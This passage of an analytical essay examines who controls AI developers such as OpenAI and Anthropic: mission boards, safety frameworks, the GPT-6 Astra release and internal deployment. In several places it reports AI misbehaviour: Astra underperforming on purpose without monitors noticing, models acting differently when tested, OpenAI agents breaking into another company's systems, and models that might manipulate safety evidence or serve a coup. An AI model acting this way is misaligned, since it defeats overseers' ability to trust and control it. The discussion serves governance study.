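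But these counterexamples don't show that Anthropic's trust restrained anybody. Its founders chose the trust because they already worried about dangerous AI, and the same worry could explain their later caution. The best evidence that a mission body restrains leaders would be a case where it blocked a decision the chief executive wanted. No such case is publicly known at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the board's dismissal of Altman lasted only five days. The safety committee requested delays twice, but nobody resisted, so those requests didn't test whether it could overcome a determined executive.

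Even a guardian that stands firm might achieve little. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two developers have guardians, competitors will rush to take up any profitable projects those developers abandon. This objection is strong when a guardian stops a product that rivals can easily copy, but weaker if the company is well ahead of its rivals or the danger comes from its own unreleased models.

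### The criticism that they do too much: Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may be too weak but think critics have overlooked the danger that they may be too strong. Guardians who appoint themselves answer to nobody, and no bonus can reward them for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that benefit. They may therefore harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

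Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class stock after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to fill only two of the eleven board seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

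This board had much narrower powers than OpenAI's. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's operations and finances. The board was responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. By the board's account, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, on which the local economy depended.

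The public break was over Israel, where a licensee, Avi Zinger, had sold the ice cream since the late 1980s. The board objected to sales in the territories that Israel has held since 1967. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales on the basis of location, so Zinger could not stop selling there and keep selling in Israel. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", but the board publicly disowned that promise.

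At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, whose licence was about to expire when the directors tried to end it, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the permanent owner of all the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board then sued Unilever. The two sides settled that December, with Unilever agreeing to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, but were soon back in court over how Unilever carried out the settlement. In 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit, which removed board chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.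 Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

The cost to Unilever is less certain than Fried and Reiter suggest. They note that the shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and a news report they cite attributes the loss to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, later announced his retirement, but by then he had made a failed bid for another company's consumer health business and an activist investor had joined Unilever's board.

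*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, reads the case the opposite way, arguing that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed to a parent company that nobody checks. The facts support both readings. The directors misjudged what they could achieve, and Unilever could defeat them because it controlled everything except the mission and the brand.

### What two failures can show

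Fried and Reiter see the same two harms at OpenAI, to investors and to the mission. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stake in 2023, Altman returned, and researchers they describe as the most safety-minded, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI fits this account less clearly than the ice-cream case does. Its investors soon held shares worth far more than before. The outside review found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not over product safety, so it is not clear that his return produced the opposite of what they wanted on safety. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives.

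Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no means of dismissing them. They found two companies with such guardians, and both had a public breakdown. That sounds damning, but if the true chance of a breakdown were only 30 per cent, two companies out of two would still fail 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The length of the experiments matters too. Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before the break and OpenAI's almost five, which amounts to one breakdown in roughly 13 years of operation. Fried and Reiter are careful on this point: they do not claim that such guardians will always cause harm, only that investors would be unwise to ignore the record. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

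Other companies whose controllers choose their own successors have done much better. A charitable trust holds about 80 per cent of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter set these cases aside because both controllers need the company's profits to pay for their charitable work. The contrast suggests that the danger comes from a mission that requires the company to lose money, rather than from letting controllers choose their own successors.

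The two breakdowns also had different causes. Ben & Jerry's directors could make an announcement but had no control over what Unilever did with the trademarks. At OpenAI, the directors had full legal control, but they could not make the staff work for anyone except Altman. In both cases the directors took a step that depended on people they did not control and had not won over. These cases illustrate the risk, but two are too few to estimate how often it will arise at other companies.

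Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's present guardians will do too much in the near future. OpenAI presumably chose directors who would behave differently from the previous ones, rivals have caught up, engineers could take a project elsewhere if OpenAI abandoned it, and the Foundation gains when the company does. Other critics give much the same reasons for expecting guardians to do too little.

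### Proposed remedies

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, divides responsible self-government into writing rules, applying them, and monitoring the results. He thinks Anthropic does the first two fairly well and is weakest at monitoring. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble long before outsiders did. Anthropic has warned investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, that it does not monitor every use of them, and that it may lose track of how its own processes work as Claude writes most of its code.

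He proposes an independent evaluator. Who leaders would then answer to depends on who hires the evaluator and who reads the findings. If management controls both the hiring and access to the findings, leaders would answer mainly to themselves. An evaluator who reported directly to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee would give them a source of information other than the executives they are supposed to oversee. Publishing the findings would also inform customers, investors and regulators. An evaluator cannot stop a release, but its findings would make it harder for trustees or committee members to claim that they had not known of a danger.

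In a July lecture, Gadinis (2026) described another way to hold directors liable, through a duty that applies to ordinary Delaware corporations as well as PBCs. Boards must try to maintain systems for monitoring risks that are critical to the business, and a board that doesn't try breaches its duty of loyalty. Gadinis argues that consumer safety would become a critical risk if a jury found a product's design unreasonably dangerous. The usual protection from damages does not cover disloyalty, so directors would be more exposed than under the balancing duty. But they would still answer to shareholders for harm to the company, and a court would consider whether they had tried to monitor the risk, not whether the product was safe.

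Publishing governance agreements takes little effort and lets outsiders see who can overrule whom. Anthropic published its trust agreement when it filed to list its shares, but OpenAI has not released the contract that sets out its safety committee's powers. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an announcement of her report, predicts that listing will further weaken companies' incentive to put mission above profit, but will also give campaigners new tools in shareholder activism and securities law. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices, and regulators can take action against it. Such suits may be hard to win. Unilever's investors sued over its disclosures about the Ben & Jerry's dispute, but the court dismissed the case because they had not shown that the company intended to deceive them.

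Another proposal is for companies to write missions that a court can apply. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, suggests that a developer could promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. It also recommends a right to block specific actions instead of a right to be consulted about them, with a threshold clear enough for a judge to tell whether the company crossed it. Leaders would then answer to the mission body and, if they ignored it, to a court. This would solve the problem of the two boards with different weights, since a judge can tell whether an evaluation took place. But a named test may be out of date within a year, and a company can pass it while neglecting dangers the test does not measure. Someone with the right to sue would still have to bring the case.

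Fried and Reiter favour giving investors the power to dismiss guardians, which they call a "kill switch". They expect companies that adopt guardians in future to include one. A kill switch would make guardians answer to investors and reduce the risk of another case like Ben & Jerry's, but they acknowledge that it would also make guardians less able to protect the public. A guardian whom investors can dismiss for costing them money will find it hard to recommend an expensive delay.

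When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, they understood that a large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could end its trust. Since the November listing, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust. The trustees therefore answer more to the executives and staff they are supposed to restrain than to the outside investors Fried and Reiter wanted to protect.

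## Which decisions executives make themselves

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can choose directors, but executives normally decide whether to train, use or release a particular model. They do so under a safety framework, a company policy on how to test models for severe dangers and what precautions to take at each level of danger. These frameworks also set out who recommends a decision, who makes it, who is told about it and who can reverse it.

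### Decision rights in the safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both leave the final decision with management.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |
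| Who hears about it | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports | The board and the trust, promptly after the decision |
| Who can reverse it | The board | Nobody expressly, but the board and the trust must approve one kind of decision beforehand |
| Use inside the company | Covers agents used only internally if they are a substantial advance | Covers internal models much riskier than those already analysed in public |
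| Left unsaid | When the committee must learn of a decision | How the board or the trust could stop a decision it disagreed with |

In Fama and Jensen's theory, managers propose important decisions and directors approve them. Here the chief executive approves model releases, and the directors review them afterwards if they choose to. This matters most when a board is divided or slow, because releases don't have to wait for the directors' approval.

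OpenAI's advisory group cannot delay a release. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can decide without it.

Anthropic's exception applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report in that case. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an employee apparently decides whether management needs that approval. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

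Executives also play a large part in changing the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's original promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise such commitments. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

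The other three American developers' frameworks from 2025 were less specific about which individuals decide. Google DeepMind gave the decision to internal governance bodies, Meta gave it to senior managers, and xAI planned to assign each risk to a named "risk owner". A board's right to reverse decisions would constrain executives less at Meta or xAI than at OpenAI, because Zuckerberg and Musk choose the directors who would use it.

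### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework sets two main thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

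Staff first run automated tests and send a capabilities report to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. A second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designated colleague decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

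In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded, after several days of results, that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | Announced this and said it would slow Astra's development |
| 18 August | Said it had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing a new version of the framework |
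| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under stricter security rules |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The first date comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the August pause from eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework evidently affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed parts of the work for several weeks and strengthened its protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help in a test, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor.

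OpenAI did not say in its September announcements who approved the release or whether the board's committee had reviewed it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Sam Altman or someone he designated (see also Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee can legally halt a release, but the public does not know whether it considered halting this one.

The thresholds also left much to judgment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's framework lists this ability only as a subject for research, so it does not trigger safeguards by itself. Somebody had to decide that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring. A critique of the framework's 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness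 Framework*, had objected that it was a weak commitment because it did not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

Executives sometimes use this discretion to hold a model back. In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

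On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and it must make large payments for computing power whether or not it releases anything. The pause is good evidence that its leaders will accept a commercial cost. But Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer resume releases without the board's approval, unless the case for resuming rests heavily on marginal risk.

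### Why boards depend on executives for information

A board can reverse only the decisions it knows about. OpenAI's committee may demand reports from management, but its members must first suspect there is something to ask about. Directors work part-time, while executives see test results daily and decide which problems are serious enough to report to the board. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had learned of one important release only after it happened.

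Executives also decide how to organise the staff who produce the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, executives can reassign the staff whose tests the committee relies on, and the framework makes executives responsible for funding the work.

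Both companies have some channels that reduce this dependence. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports and updates its board every quarter on staff complaints that the company has broken its policy. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go straight to a director.

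In November 2026 OpenAI also began letting four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company to assess its models and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangement resembles the independent evaluator that Gadinis proposed for Anthropic. It will help the board most if the evaluators can choose what to examine.

Executives may in turn come to depend on their models for information. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might soon do much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A director would then rely on an executive's summary of an analysis done largely by the model being assessed, or by a similar one.

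### Models used only inside the company

When a company releases a model publicly, customers, competitors, journalists and independent researchers may find faults and publicise them. If the company uses a model only internally, few people besides its staff can do this, and staff may have signed confidentiality agreements or hold valuable shares. OpenAI's agents came to public attention in July 2026 after breaking into another company's systems. If they had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might not have heard until much later.

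Internal use can also be more dangerous than its small number of users suggests. A model that helps to build its successors may be able to influence how the company trains and tests them. Staff may also have versions with fewer restrictions than customers get. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before anyone uses it internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long, and its section on internal deployment takes up less than one page, although a longer section covers simulations of the model's behaviour on the company's own coding tasks.

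Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the day staff start using the model. A full risk report may come up to six months after the previous one. If the report needs outside review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within another 30 days. The longest wait for an outside opinion on a model that entered use just after a report is therefore roughly

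6 months + 7 days + 30 days ≈ 7 months

Employees and directors would know much sooner than outsiders. A pause on general release, like Anthropic's in November, does not by itself stop the company from using newer models internally, so the gap between what staff and outsiders have seen could grow.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of this ground. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes

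- their internal governance practices;
- how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model escaping oversight.

They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through California public records requests. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires an anonymous channel whose reports reach the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. Boards can therefore learn of dangers even if the chief executive does not tell them.

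The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May under this law, shows how little a company may disclose about who decides. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company approves releases, and it covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, though the statute names that risk as just one example.

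New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Neither law requires a developer to give its board the final decision on a model. SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

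### The argument that AI removes staff as a check

Frameworks and boards formally restrain leaders, but leaders also need employees to carry out their decisions, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for employees' cooperation. They mainly worry about a small group seizing control of a state, but their reasoning also applies within a company.

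Davidson and colleagues start from the observation that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike or leak plans. If AI can do these people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their consent. They identify three things that would make this dangerous: AI workers that are loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models. The head of an AI company might be able to arrange all three, because the company trains the models and controls who uses them.

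A simple calculation shows how automation changes the power to refuse. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and a project needs the work of any 800 of them. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of that work, the project needs 800 × (1 − *a*) people, and staff can stop it only if more than

1,000 − 800 × (1 − *a*) = 200 + 800*a*

of them refuse to take part.

| Share of the work AI does | Refusals needed to stop the project |
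|---|---|
| None | More than 200 |
| 26% | More than 408 |
| 50% | More than 600 |
| 90% | More than 920 |

The 2026 evidence suggests that AI developers have moved some way down this table. Anthropic reported in an October filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code its staff contributed in September. That figure probably overstates the shift, because writing code is only part of the work and engineers increasingly direct and review what Claude writes. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

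Under Anthropic's policy, a company reaches the threshold for this kind of automation if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. So its leaders still need their researchers, but the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took only six months.

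The calculation also assumes that employees are interchangeable, which they are not. If AI did 90 per cent of the work, a few people might still control the computers, approve code changes or hold the access keys to the models. They could stop a project by refusing to cooperate, even if hundreds of others were willing to continue. But a chief executive would find it easier to fill a few posts with loyal people than to win over a thousand employees.

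A weaker staff does not always favour the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to leave protected Altman from the board. If AI had been able to do most of their work and the directors had controlled access to the models, the board could have let the employees leave and kept the company running under someone else. Automation shifts power from employees to whoever can instruct the AI. That is normally management, so a board that wanted to use its legal authority in a crisis would have to secure access to the systems beforehand.

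### What still constrains leaders

Competitors limit what one company's leaders can do, because customers and governments can turn to another developer with similar models. Davidson and colleagues' argument is therefore most worrying if one company gets far ahead. Anthropic has promised that if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automation threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But competition also encourages haste, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge in their provisions on marginal risk.

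Courts and governments control things that a company needs and that AI researchers, human or artificial, cannot replace, such as enforceable contracts, bank accounts, electricity and imported chips. They can also send its leaders to prison. But officials need information in time to act. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Courts usually act even later, after someone has suffered harm and brought a case.

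Anthropic has also tried to make its models part of the check. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help with them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Millions of copies of a model that refused reliably could be a stronger check than employees who fear for their jobs. But the copies have the same training, so a way to make one comply would probably work on the others.

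Leaders may also have access to versions of models that do not refuse requests. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of each model with almost no safety refusals, to measure what a determined attacker could get from it. Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers with highly automated research restrict what insiders can do with such systems, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic describes this as an ambition for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. That would restrain a chief executive only if the results went to someone the chief executive could not dismiss.
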